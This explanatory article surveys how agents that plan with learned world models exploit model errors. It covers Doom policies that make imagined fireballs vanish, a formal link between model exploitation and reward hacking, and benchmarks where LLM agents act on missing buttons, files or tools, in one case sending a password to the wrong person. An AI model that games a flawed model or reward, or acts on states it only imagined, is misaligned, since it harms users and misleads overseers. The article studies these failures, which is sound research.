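Suppose the robot's model mistakes a real doorway for a wall. The room behind it is worth 10, but the robot keeps taking the route worth 5. It never tries the doorway, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. A false high value, by contrast, attracts the agent. In BorderWorld, an agent whose model kept learning would hit the wall repeatedly, and the model could learn that moving west there leaves the agent where it is. The border squares would still have a false value of 1, but no predicted step would lead to them.

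*RL Lecture 18* (Hayes, 2007) makes the same point about worlds that change. If something blocks the agent's usual route, the agent gets less reward than its model predicted and starts to explore. But if a shortcut opens up, the agent may never discover it. A variant called Dyna-Q+ therefore adds a bonus to moves that the agent hasn't tried for a long time.

Planning spreads low values as well as high ones. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that the agent then avoids the actions that would have produced the missing data. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value favours overestimates, but over time online learning tends to correct the overestimates the agent acts on and leave underestimates uncorrected. An offline agent can't correct either.

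### When imagined data hides real reward

One failure of Dyna-style learning mostly involved values that were too low. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used Dyna-style method, on OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated robot tasks that are similar and use the same physics engine. MBPO adds imagined steps to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that learns only from real ones. By default, 95% of MBPO's training data is imagined.

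MBPO consistently beat SAC on six Gym tasks, but it never outperformed a random policy on six of the 15 DeepMind tasks, although SAC learned them with the same settings. ALM, a quite different Dyna-style method, showed the same pattern. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the failing tasks, and none worked consistently.

The rollouts were only one step long, so errors couldn't compound. But the models were inaccurate even on their own training data. The typical error was well below 25% of the size of the correct answer on the Gym tasks, above 25% on the failing DeepMind tasks, and above 100% on the two with a one-legged hopping robot. Model error explains only part of the failure, because when the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, the agents could learn again but still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks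 in that test.

If the agents had been pursuing hallucinated reward, their value estimates should have been too high. The estimates were too high on some tasks with a four-legged robot, but mostly they were far too low or close to zero.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced much of this to how MBPO trains its model. A single network predicts both the reward and the change in state. Because the two are on different scales, the network learned the reward badly on the DeepMind tasks and predicted values near zero. Most of the agent's training data was imagined, so these false zeros outnumbered the real rewards. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the model's predictions less reliable.

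The fix was to rescale the two targets separately and predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that this later paper counts as failures, and it still did well on Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The hopping tasks remained unsolved, partly because of a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly. Dyna-style planning can still work on these tasks, since DreamerV3, which also trains on imagined experience, does very well on the DeepMind suite.

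The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis only partly explains this failure. False value did pass from imagined steps into real states, but much of it came from the predicted reward rather than the value of an unreachable state. It was also usually too low, so the agents were missing real reward rather than pursuing reward that didn't exist. Making them more cautious about imagined data didn't help. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two MBPO variants that filter out uncertain imagined steps, one of which also lowers their rewards. Neither did better than a random policy until it got the same repair.

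## How a policy exploits a flawed model, and how far ahead it can safely plan

Most of the agents described so far mixed imagined steps with real ones. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, instead trained policies entirely inside a learned copy of a video game, then tested them in the game itself. Some of the policies did very well in the copy but no better than chance in the game.

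### A learned copy of Doom

The game was a level of Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved at an average score of 750.

The agent had three parts. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. A second network, which kept a memory of the game so far, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both learned from 10,000 games of random play. The third part, the policy, used a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable weights to turn the current 64 numbers and the second network's memory into a movement. An evolutionary search tested 64 versions of the policy at a time, each in 16 imagined games, and moved towards the versions that survived longest.

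In early runs, the search found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing any fireballs in some games. In other games, when a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear, which no movement does in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons. The model had learned from random play, so a policy that moves more purposefully can reach situations that the model's training data barely cover. The policy could also read the model's memory, which they compare to seeing inside the game engine. The search could therefore find movements that changed this memory in useful ways, whether or not those movements were related to dodging.

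### Why a noisier model was harder to exploit

The model predicts several possible next images, each with a probability and some variation around it, and draws one at random. A monster might fire in one and not in another.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose a monster has a 10% chance of firing. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%, and at 1.15 it rises to about 13%. At 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at 0.1 to roughly three in ten billion. A higher temperature also increases the variation around each outcome, so the imagined fireballs move less predictably.

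Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games. The ± figures give the spread between games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
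| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policy trained at a temperature of 0.10 almost always reached the limit in the model, but in the game it survived for slightly less time than a policy that moved at random. At this temperature the imagined monsters don't fire, whatever the player does, so almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score and the search doesn't select for dodging. This is a slightly different problem from the disappearing fireballs. The result at 1.00 looks more like exploitation, because the monsters do fire there and the policy still scored about a third higher in the model than in the game.

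At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the game than in the model. A trick that relies on one exact sequence of predictions is likely to fail if the next draw can differ. Dodging works across many draws and also in the game. But extra noise makes the imagined game harder than the real one, and at 1.30 the policy learned less, although its scores varied much less from game to game.

The remedy has two weaknesses. It adds noise everywhere, including where the model is accurate. Also, Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting in the table only because they tested every policy in the real game. A designer who had only the model's scores would have chosen 0.10.

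### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal definition of what the search did in Doom. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π in the world, averaged over the possible starting states, and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The rewards are the same in both, and only the predicted next states differ. The model is exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

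J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, π is better than π′ in the world but worse in the model. The phantom doorway fits this definition because the model ranks it above the usual route. The imagined broom cupboard doesn't, because the model still ranks the usual route first.

The definition concerns only how the model ranks the policies. If the Doom model at a temperature of 0.10 gave every policy the same score, it wouldn't be exploitable in this sense, because it would never rank a worse policy above a better one. The paper calls such a model trivial. It calls a model equivalent to the world if the two rank all the available policies in the same order, even if the model's values are wrong.

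The main theorem is that every other model is exploitable, provided the set of available policies contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the agent can take some available policy, adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction, and still have an available policy. The set of all policies that choose actions by fixed probabilities in each state meets this condition.

### Why nearly every wrong model is exploitable

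Suppose the robot passes two stiff doors on its round. There is a reward of 4 behind each, and the robot continues along the corridor whether or not it gets through. The first door opens on half of all attempts and the second on a quarter, but the model has these the wrong way round. The robot tries the first door with probability x and the second with probability y. Ignoring discounting,

J = 2x + y and Ĵ = x + 2y

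In the world, trying only the first door is worth 2 and trying only the second is worth 1. The model reverses these values, so it is exploitable. Yet in both the world and the model, the best policy is to try both doors every time.

The proof uses gradients. The gradient of a value is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that value fastest. Here it is (2, 1) for the world and (1, 2) for the model. Because these directions differ, some changes raise one value and lower the other. If the robot tries the first door a little more often and the second a little less, J rises and Ĵ falls, so the old and new policies form an exploitable pair. Gradients that point in exactly opposite directions also produce such pairs. No exploitable pairs exist only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy, and then all policies have the same ranking in the model and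 the world.

The designer can't avoid the problem by considering only good policies. A model that ranks any two policies wrongly will also rank some pair wrongly among the policies close to the best one. This is because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients of the value in the world and in the model point the same way throughout even a small region, they do so everywhere. For example, the robot could always try the first door and try the second 90% of the time, or the other way round. The first policy is worth 2.9 in the world and 2.8 in the model, and the second is worth 2.8 in the world and 2.9 in the model, so the model ranks them wrongly. The theorem also covers policies that are nearly deterministic, meaning that they almost always choose the same action in a given state.

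If the robot is limited to deterministic policies, it has only four in this example, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the model is accurate about the first door but gives the second a 37.5% chance of opening, so that Ĵ = 2x + 1.5y. The model then ranks the four policies correctly, but it misranks some policies once the robot can randomise. Trying the first door 60% of the time and never trying the second is worth 1.2 in both the world and the model. Always trying the second door and never the first is worth 1 in the world but 1.5 in the model, so the model wrongly ranks it higher.

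### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit how large or small a reversal is. The last pair near the best policy differed by only 0.1, which a designer might not care about.

It also does not show that an optimiser will find a bad pair. Suppose the robot starts by trying neither door and repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises Ĵ fastest. The policy's real value rises at every step, and the robot ends up with the best policy. The definition requires only that a badly ranked pair exists, whatever route the optimiser takes. This feature comes from a definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). They chose it because researchers understand little about how deep reinforcement learning moves through the possible policies, and they accept that it makes the definition conservative.

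*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats the condition as too strict for reward functions. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when an imperfect reward is a reasonable guide to the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, but optimising the imperfect reward produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. A similar test for world models would separate the Doom results more usefully. With random play as the base policy, the policies trained at 0.10 and 0.50 would narrowly fail, and the one trained at 1.00 would easily pass despite its inflated score.

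The location of the model's errors also matters. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes exploitation as essentially unavoidable for imperfect models but concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high. If so, the designer can address the worst reversals without removing every small one.

### How model errors affect the value of a policy

To limit the size of the reversals, we first need to know how wrong the model can be about the value of a single policy. The standard result, the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002), bounds the difference between a policy's value in the world and its value in the model.

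Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. The error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities, which is the amount of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. For example, if a step succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the error is 0.01. The effective horizon is h = 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above h.

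With correct rewards, the original lemma limits the difference in value to

δ h (h − 1)

This limit grows with roughly the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon gives errors more time to build up and more reward to affect. At long horizons the limit becomes meaningless because it exceeds the most any policy can be worth. At δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000, for example, it is 9,990, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000.

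Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to how the usual proofs add up errors. Those proofs in effect allow the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so after 200 steps they have counted 200% of it. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much of the probability is still in the right place. That is at least 99% after one step and at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, after 200 steps. It can never fall below zero. Their limit is

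h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

and they constructed an example that reaches it exactly. For an error of 0.01, the two versions give:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The improvement makes little difference at short horizons. At long horizons, the new limit is at least a possible size of error, but it is hardly reassuring, because a model that misplaces 1% of the probability per step could be off by about half of a policy's value at a horizon of 100.

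### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this limit to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan without a large reversal. The designer chooses a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts as large only if one policy scores higher by more than ε in the world and the other scores higher by more than ε in the model.

Suppose such a pair exists. The model's errors about the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε. But the simulation lemma limits the error for each policy, so if that limit is no more than ε, there can't be such a pair. Solving for the longest horizon that satisfies this gives

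H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

No reversal larger than the tolerance is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is no longer than H.

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error (δ) of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so the model has to be 100 times more accurate for the agent to plan about nine times further ahead.

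The formula is exact in the sense that some models do produce a reversal of this size. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 for every step it stays up. It can walk safely, or it can walk in a way that has a 1% chance of a fall at each step, and it earns nothing after a fall. The model swaps the two walks. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe walk is worth 11 in the world and 10 in the model, and the risky walk is worth 10 in the world and 11 in the model, so the model's value is off by exactly 1 for each walk. At a horizon of 101, the robot would choose the risky walk, worth 50.5 in the world, over the safe one, worth 101.

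A longer horizon requires a much more accurate model, partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward grows. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the largest possible value at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible value, the same limit allows a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 for an error δ of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001.

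The tolerance also doesn't limit how much the agent loses. If the model ranks a bad policy only slightly above a good one, the pair doesn't count as a reversal, however much better the good policy is in the world. According to Lobel and Parr, the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the best policy in the world by up to twice the limit in the simulation lemma. With a tolerance of 1, the agent could therefore lose up to 2.

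A bigger difficulty is that δ is the error in the worst state. At the phantom doorway, the model puts all of the probability in the wrong place, so δ is 1 even if the model is perfect everywhere else. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 2, even for a robot that never goes near the doorway. The formula is most useful when a model is slightly wrong everywhere, but hallucinated states usually come from large errors in a few places.

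The worst-case error is also a poor guide to the actual reversal. The paper calculated both for small worlds with three states and an effective horizon of 10. One model had an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another had a smaller error of 0.64 but a larger reversal of 4.35. The theory allowed reversals of more than 8 in both cases. A third model, with an error of 0.14, ranked every policy in the test correctly.

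### Shorter plans when data are scarce

A designer can shorten the effective horizon by planning with a lower discount factor than the task's own. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can improve a policy even when computation is unlimited.

They wanted a policy that did well at the true horizon, h₀, but let the agent plan with a shorter one, h. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them but estimates the transitions from n samples of each action in each state, then with probability 1 − p it loses at most

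(h₀ − h) + 2h² √( ln(2SAN / p) / (2n) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be best under some set of transitions. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planning horizon gets longer. The second term comes from errors in the model. It grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. With little data, a short horizon is the best compromise between the two.

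N counts the policies that are really in competition, and it depends on the horizon. An agent that maximizes only the next reward takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in the predicted next state can't change its choice. As the horizon gets longer, N grows until nearly every policy is in competition. The effect is the same as in the optimizer's curse. Jiang and colleagues compare it to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its training data.

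They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Even at 0.65, the effective horizon is less than three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. These worlds probably favour short plans, though, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so an early choice soon stops mattering.

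Short plans can hurt performance much more when the goal is far away. At an effective horizon of 11, a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away counts for less than 0.1, so the robot would ignore a distant charging station even if its model of the route were perfect. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation could choose a reasonable horizon. They planned with a model built from part of the data, then evaluated the policy in a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data they tried. But as with the two models trained on separate halves of the robot's logs, cross-validation can't reveal a mistake that both models share.

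The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains the agent to predict how much error will build up around each state, and to plan further ahead where it predicts little error. The robot could then make long plans in the corridors it knows and short ones near the doorway, so a bad prediction there wouldn't shorten its plans everywhere.

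An agent that imagines only five steps can still have an effective horizon of 100 steps if it adds an estimate of the last state's value that uses γ = 0.99. Shortening the rollout makes the agent rely less on the model's later predictions but more on the value estimate, which is one reason longer rollouts sometimes help.

Replanning after every step may also limit the effect of model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a decision-time planner that adjusts a short sequence of actions to increase the predicted return. On a task where a two-part pendulum must swing upright, the predicted returns were close to the actual ones over 30 test episodes. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are probably responsible. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and the model may be unusually accurate there.

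### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in almost the same way as model exploitation, except that the world stays the same and the reward function changes. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot may ignore the kitchen, but the reward never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

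At the phantom doorway, a wrong prediction of the next state therefore counts as exploitation, and a wrong prediction of the reward counts as hacking. A wrong value estimate counts as neither, because both definitions use exact values.

The proof that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward functions doesn't apply to world models. A policy's value changes in proportion to the rewards, but it depends on the transitions in a more complicated way, because each transition affects which states the agent reaches later. The proof based on gradients covers both reward functions and world models.

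*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that every case of exploitation has a corresponding case of hacking. For any two policies that the model ranks wrongly, one can keep the true transitions and define a new reward that rewards the agent for the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often and penalizes it for those that the better policy visits more often. This reward ranks the worse policy higher, as the model did. The result is limited, because reversing the sign of the true reward would also reverse the ranking of the two policies, and the new reward needn't match the model's ranking of any others.

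The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward function rewards the robot for every left turn and another rewards it for every right turn. They rank "always turn left" and "always turn right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no error in the robot's map can produce this reversal, because a robot that always turns left makes the same number of left turns wherever it ends up.

The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Apart from a degenerate case, designers can then always find an imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking of the policies but isn't equivalent to it. There is no such guarantee for world models. In the paper's counterexample, though, no model error could make the agent misrank the three policies, because their order is the same under every possible set of transitions.

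The difference between a route that does the task well and one that is realistic matters when people try to correct a model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of a maze in which one imagined route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall and another takes seven steps around it. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the first, and training on that choice would reinforce the error. The researchers propose asking which route is more realistic, then training the model to make that route more probable. In their method, RENEW, people are asked mostly about states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

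In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the states at random raised it to 93.2%. But the comparisons came from a program with access to the true maze, not from people, and the tests measured the model's predictions, not the behaviour of an agent that planned with them. Each comparison also carries little information. To learn a model from scratch, the basic method needed about a million comparisons to match what could be learned from 1,000 real transitions.

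## Agents that set out for subgoals they cannot reach

Shorter plans give a model fewer chances to go wrong, but a robot that has to reach a distant charging station can't rely on them. It can instead divide the journey into stages. A generator, which is a model trained to propose states, suggests places along the way, and the robot picks one as its subgoal. If the generator proposes a state that the robot can't reach, the robot may set out for it anyway, and the hallucinated state becomes its goal.

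In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) call any proposed state or set of states a target, and any method that uses targets target-assisted planning. This includes Dyna, whose target is the imagined next state, and planners that aim for subgoals many steps away. Many of these planners assume that the agent can reach any target they generate.

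### Impossible and blocked targets

Zhao and colleagues built a grid world called SwordShieldMonster to study this. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster, and it gets a reward only for defeating the monster. The episode ends if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent can't drop items it has picked up.

Some targets in this world are reachable, meaning some policy would eventually get the agent there. Others, such as a grid with no agent in it, are impossible because they match no state of the game. The rest are blocked because, although they are real states, the agent can't get to them from its current one. For example, an agent that has the sword can never return to a state without it.

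Blocked targets are easy to miss because they look normal. The agent may even have been in that state ten steps earlier. A check for realistic images could reject the grid with no agent, but it would accept a grid with the sword back on the ground. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent that already has both items plans to reach the monster through a state where it has neither.

### Value the agent will never collect

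Suppose the agent is in state s and commits to a target g. It gives up after τ steps if it hasn't arrived. Let D be the number of steps it takes to reach g, which is infinite if it never does. Zhao and colleagues define the target's utility as

U = r + γᵏ V(sₖ), where k = min(D, τ)

Here r is the discounted reward the agent collects on the way, and sₖ is the state it is in when it arrives or gives up. A planner that assumes the agent will reach g uses V(g) in place of V(sₖ). This makes no difference if the agent does reach g, but otherwise the plan's estimated value includes the value of a state the agent never reaches.

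Suppose an agent has the sword and needs the shield. Defeating the monster is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The real route, which includes getting the shield, takes 15 steps and is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The generator proposes a state in which the agent has the shield but not the sword and is five steps from victory. That state is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the planner also estimates that the state is three steps away, it scores the plan at 0.9³ × 0.66, or about 0.48, and ranks it above the real route.

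The agent can't lose its sword, so it never reaches the subgoal. The plan is worth only 0.9¹⁰ × 0.23, or about 0.08, if the agent gives up after ten steps no closer to the shield than when it started, and nothing if the agent steps into lava while trying.

As with a real room behind the phantom doorway, the value of 0.66 is correct for an agent that can reach the target, which here requires picking up the shield first. The error is in the estimate that this agent can reach it, so a more accurate value function wouldn't fix the plan. When the target is impossible, its value is unreliable too, as it was for the border squares in BorderWorld.

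### Learning how long a target takes to reach

Zhao and colleagues consider it impossible in general to stop the generator from hallucinating, so they add a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, which estimates how long the agent would take to reach each target. The planner can then reject targets that the agent probably won't reach. The evaluator learns from the agent's ordinary experience and the generator's proposals, so the designer doesn't have to change the agent or the generator.

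After each real step from s to s′, the evaluator updates its estimate for a target g:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

If s′ belongs to the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the episode ends in s′ without reaching the target, D(s′, g) is infinite. This is bootstrapping again, but with step counts instead of rewards.

When a target is reachable, the evaluator learns distances by counting back from the zeros. It learns a distance of 1 for a state one step away, 2 for the state before it, and so on. An unreachable target never produces a zero. Suppose the evaluator first estimates that such a target is four steps away from every state. Each update then moves an estimate towards 5. Once the estimates reach 5, the updates move them towards 6, and they keep rising because there is no zero to lower them. Episodes that end in lava raise the estimates faster because they supply an infinite distance directly.

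The evaluator outputs a histogram that gives the probability that the agent arrives after exactly one step, two steps and so on. In the experiments it had 16 bins, and the last one covered everything longer. To get the chance of arrival within five steps, the planner adds up the first five bins. The same evaluator therefore works for planners with different time limits.

The time limit matters if the room behind the phantom doorway is real and the robot can reach it by a longer route. A Dyna agent simulates reaching the room in one step through the doorway, so it needs the probability in the first bin, which should be close to zero. A planner that only needs a subgoal can keep the room as a target, as long as it uses the distance along the longer route.

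A histogram with 16 bins can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from one that doesn't exist, because both end up in the last bin. More bins would help, but the evaluator would then have more to learn.

### Training on targets the agent never reached

An evaluator can make the same mistake as the planner if it trains on the wrong targets. A common way to train agents to reach goals is hindsight relabelling. The training program takes a step from a past episode, picks a state the agent visited in that episode, and treats it as the target, so even a failed episode provides examples of how to reach some state.

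But the agent visited all of those states, so none of them is impossible. The evaluator is never trained on impossible targets, and it may well assign one a short distance. If the program picks only states from later in the episode, it also leaves out blocked targets. More training of the same kind wouldn't fix either gap.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add targets from two other sources. Some come from the generator, so that the evaluator trains on the hallucinations it will have to assess. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers the same research, traces this idea to Talvitie's 2014 work.

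The other source is earlier episodes of the same task. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another. The program can pair a step from when the agent had only the sword with a state from the other episode, when it had only the shield. No sequence of steps connects the two, so the estimated distance keeps rising.

| Target | Example | Effect of a wrong estimate | Training targets that help most |
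|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Standing next to the shield | The agent avoids a good route and may choose a riskier one | The same episode, plus other episodes for long distances |
| Impossible | A grid with no agent in it | The agent pursues a state that doesn't exist | The generator's proposals |
| Blocked | The sword back on the ground | The agent tries to return to a state it can't return to | Other episodes of the same task |

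The proportions of the different training targets matter because training time is limited. When the researchers trained one agent's distance estimates only on generated targets, or only on targets from across all episodes, the agent became worse at judging short distances between reachable states and then did badly on new grids. Their main mixture takes half its targets from the same episode, a quarter from across all episodes of the task and a quarter from the generator.

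### Three agents in two small worlds

The paper reports eight sets of experiments, each with 20 runs from different random seeds. Six of the sets add the evaluator to three agents in two worlds. The second world, RandDistShift, also has lava, but the agent starts with the equivalent of both items and only has to reach a goal. Nothing it does there is irreversible, so no targets are blocked.

One of the agents, Skipper, generates candidate subgoals, connects them in a graph with estimated distances and rewards, and finds the best path through it. Another, LEAP, searches for a short sequence of subgoals that leads to the final goal. The third agent is a one-step version of Dyna.

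Skipper trained on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps. The researchers then tested it on new grids, some with more lava, where it started far from the monster without the sword or shield. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's targets were impossible and about 5% were blocked.

Even at these rates, a generator that proposes 20 targets independently has about an 81% chance of proposing at least one that is unreachable. The planner's search then favours that target if its value is overestimated.

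With the evaluator, Skipper's distance estimates for impossible and blocked targets became much more accurate. It chose such targets less often and did better on the new grids. The best training mixture depended on the world. In SwordShieldMonster, mixing targets from the same episode with targets from across episodes worked best, which makes sense because blocked targets were the main problem there. In RandDistShift, which has no blocked targets, using more generated targets worked better.

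LEAP was more fragile because one bad subgoal ruins the whole sequence. At the rates above, about 22% of random sequences of three subgoals would contain an unreachable one. LEAP failed so often on the 12 by 12 version of SwordShieldMonster that the researchers had to use 8 by 8 grids. The evaluator improved LEAP's results in both worlds, and the gain was larger in RandDistShift.

LEAP probably improved partly for reasons other than rejecting bad targets. In SwordShieldMonster, it did best with a training mixture that left out targets from other episodes, even though those targets are meant to expose blocked states. Zhao and colleagues think this mixture worked best because it taught LEAP the distances to reachable subgoals most efficiently. If so, the extra training data would have helped even if the generator had never hallucinated.

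The Dyna test is a cleaner check on the value of rejection. If the evaluator gave an imagined next state less than a 5% chance of following within one step, the agent cancelled the update based on that state. In both worlds, the agent's value estimates became more accurate and it collected more reward. Jafferjee and colleagues had already shown a benefit from rejecting such updates, but they used perfect knowledge of which states were hallucinated, while this evaluator had to learn to identify them. The researchers compared the Dyna agents only on the grids they had trained on. In a more random world, the 5% rule would also discard real but rare outcomes, including accidents.

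The paper and the thesis show these improvements as learning curves and don't give percentages. The evaluator helps consistently across agents and worlds, but it is hard to say how much of the damage from hallucinated targets it removes.

In the last two sets of experiments, each target covered a square and its neighbours, up to five states. Such a target is unreachable only if all of its states are unreachable. The evaluator's estimates improved in these experiments too, but the agents moved at random, so the results don't show whether the evaluator would have made them plan better.

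### Deciding whether the agent has arrived

To supply the zeros, the learning rule needs a test of whether a state belongs to the target. In a small grid, the program can compare two states directly. A robot with a camera never sees the same image twice, so someone has to decide how similar two states must be. Too strict a test makes real targets look unreachable, while too loose a test may count the robot as having entered the room when it is still outside the wall.

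Zhao and colleagues tried to build such a test for DreamerV2, an agent that plans with learned lists of numbers instead of images. Their test measures how far apart two states are, relative to how much such states normally vary. It also compares the values, rewards and discounts the agent predicts for them. Each comparison needs its own threshold.

They ran this version on Atari games for 100,000 steps and found negligible gains. They suggest that the agent's internal descriptions of states were still changing, so the evaluator had no stable targets to learn from. They also suggest that longer runs might show a benefit, but they didn't have the computing power to check. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from small grids, where the researchers could calculate the true distances.

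Even a perfect evaluator would reject real places that the agent hasn't yet learned to reach, because it estimates whether the agent would reach a target under its current policy. It also doesn't measure whether a target is worth reaching. The thesis discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The evaluator would not reject such a goal if the agent could reach it.

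### Missing buttons and files

Language models that work as agents, clicking on web pages, running commands and editing files, sometimes act on things that aren't there. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments when this is likely. They ran agents on existing benchmarks, stopped each one just before a risky decision and saved a snapshot of everything it could see. They also used a language model to write variations of these snapshots. They then gave the snapshots to other models and recorded the next action.

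One group of snapshots involves goals that can't be achieved. For example, a user might ask the agent to fill in a field that is clearly missing from the page. The models acted as if such goals were achievable in 35% to 65% of these snapshots. GPT-4o did so in 59%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46%. Across all the types of risk, the rates ranged from 26% to 44%.

In another group of snapshots, an action didn't have the expected effect. In one case, an agent had to message several people about their passwords. It tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark, but the page didn't change. The agent carried on as if it had, and sent Mark's password to Mike. Depending on the model, 21% to 56% of responses to snapshots of this type were hallucinations.

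These figures don't measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult moments to test. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Another language model assigned the scores, which matched those of human annotators about 76% of the time.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to an ordinary rate of hallucination, based on 4,398 runs in which coding agents tried to fix problems in real software. It counted a tool call as hallucinated if the call relied on something false about the agent's surroundings, such as a file that didn't exist or a function that a package didn't contain. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (about 8%) were hallucinated.

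At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. This difference doesn't show that the hallucinations caused the failures, because failed runs averaged about 30 calls and successful ones about 16, which gave the failed runs more opportunities for a mistake. The rates per call are much closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

Agents that recovered from a bad command typically needed three steps and about 22,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) to do so. In 30% of the cases traced, the agent never retried the command correctly. It continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task.

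Agents can also invent tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a test in which a model has no tools but gets a question that requires one, such as what time it is in a given town. The model may make up both a clock function and the time it returns. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented tools from real tools that don't suit the task, and counts any tool call as a hallucination if no suitable tool is available.

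### How far the comparison goes

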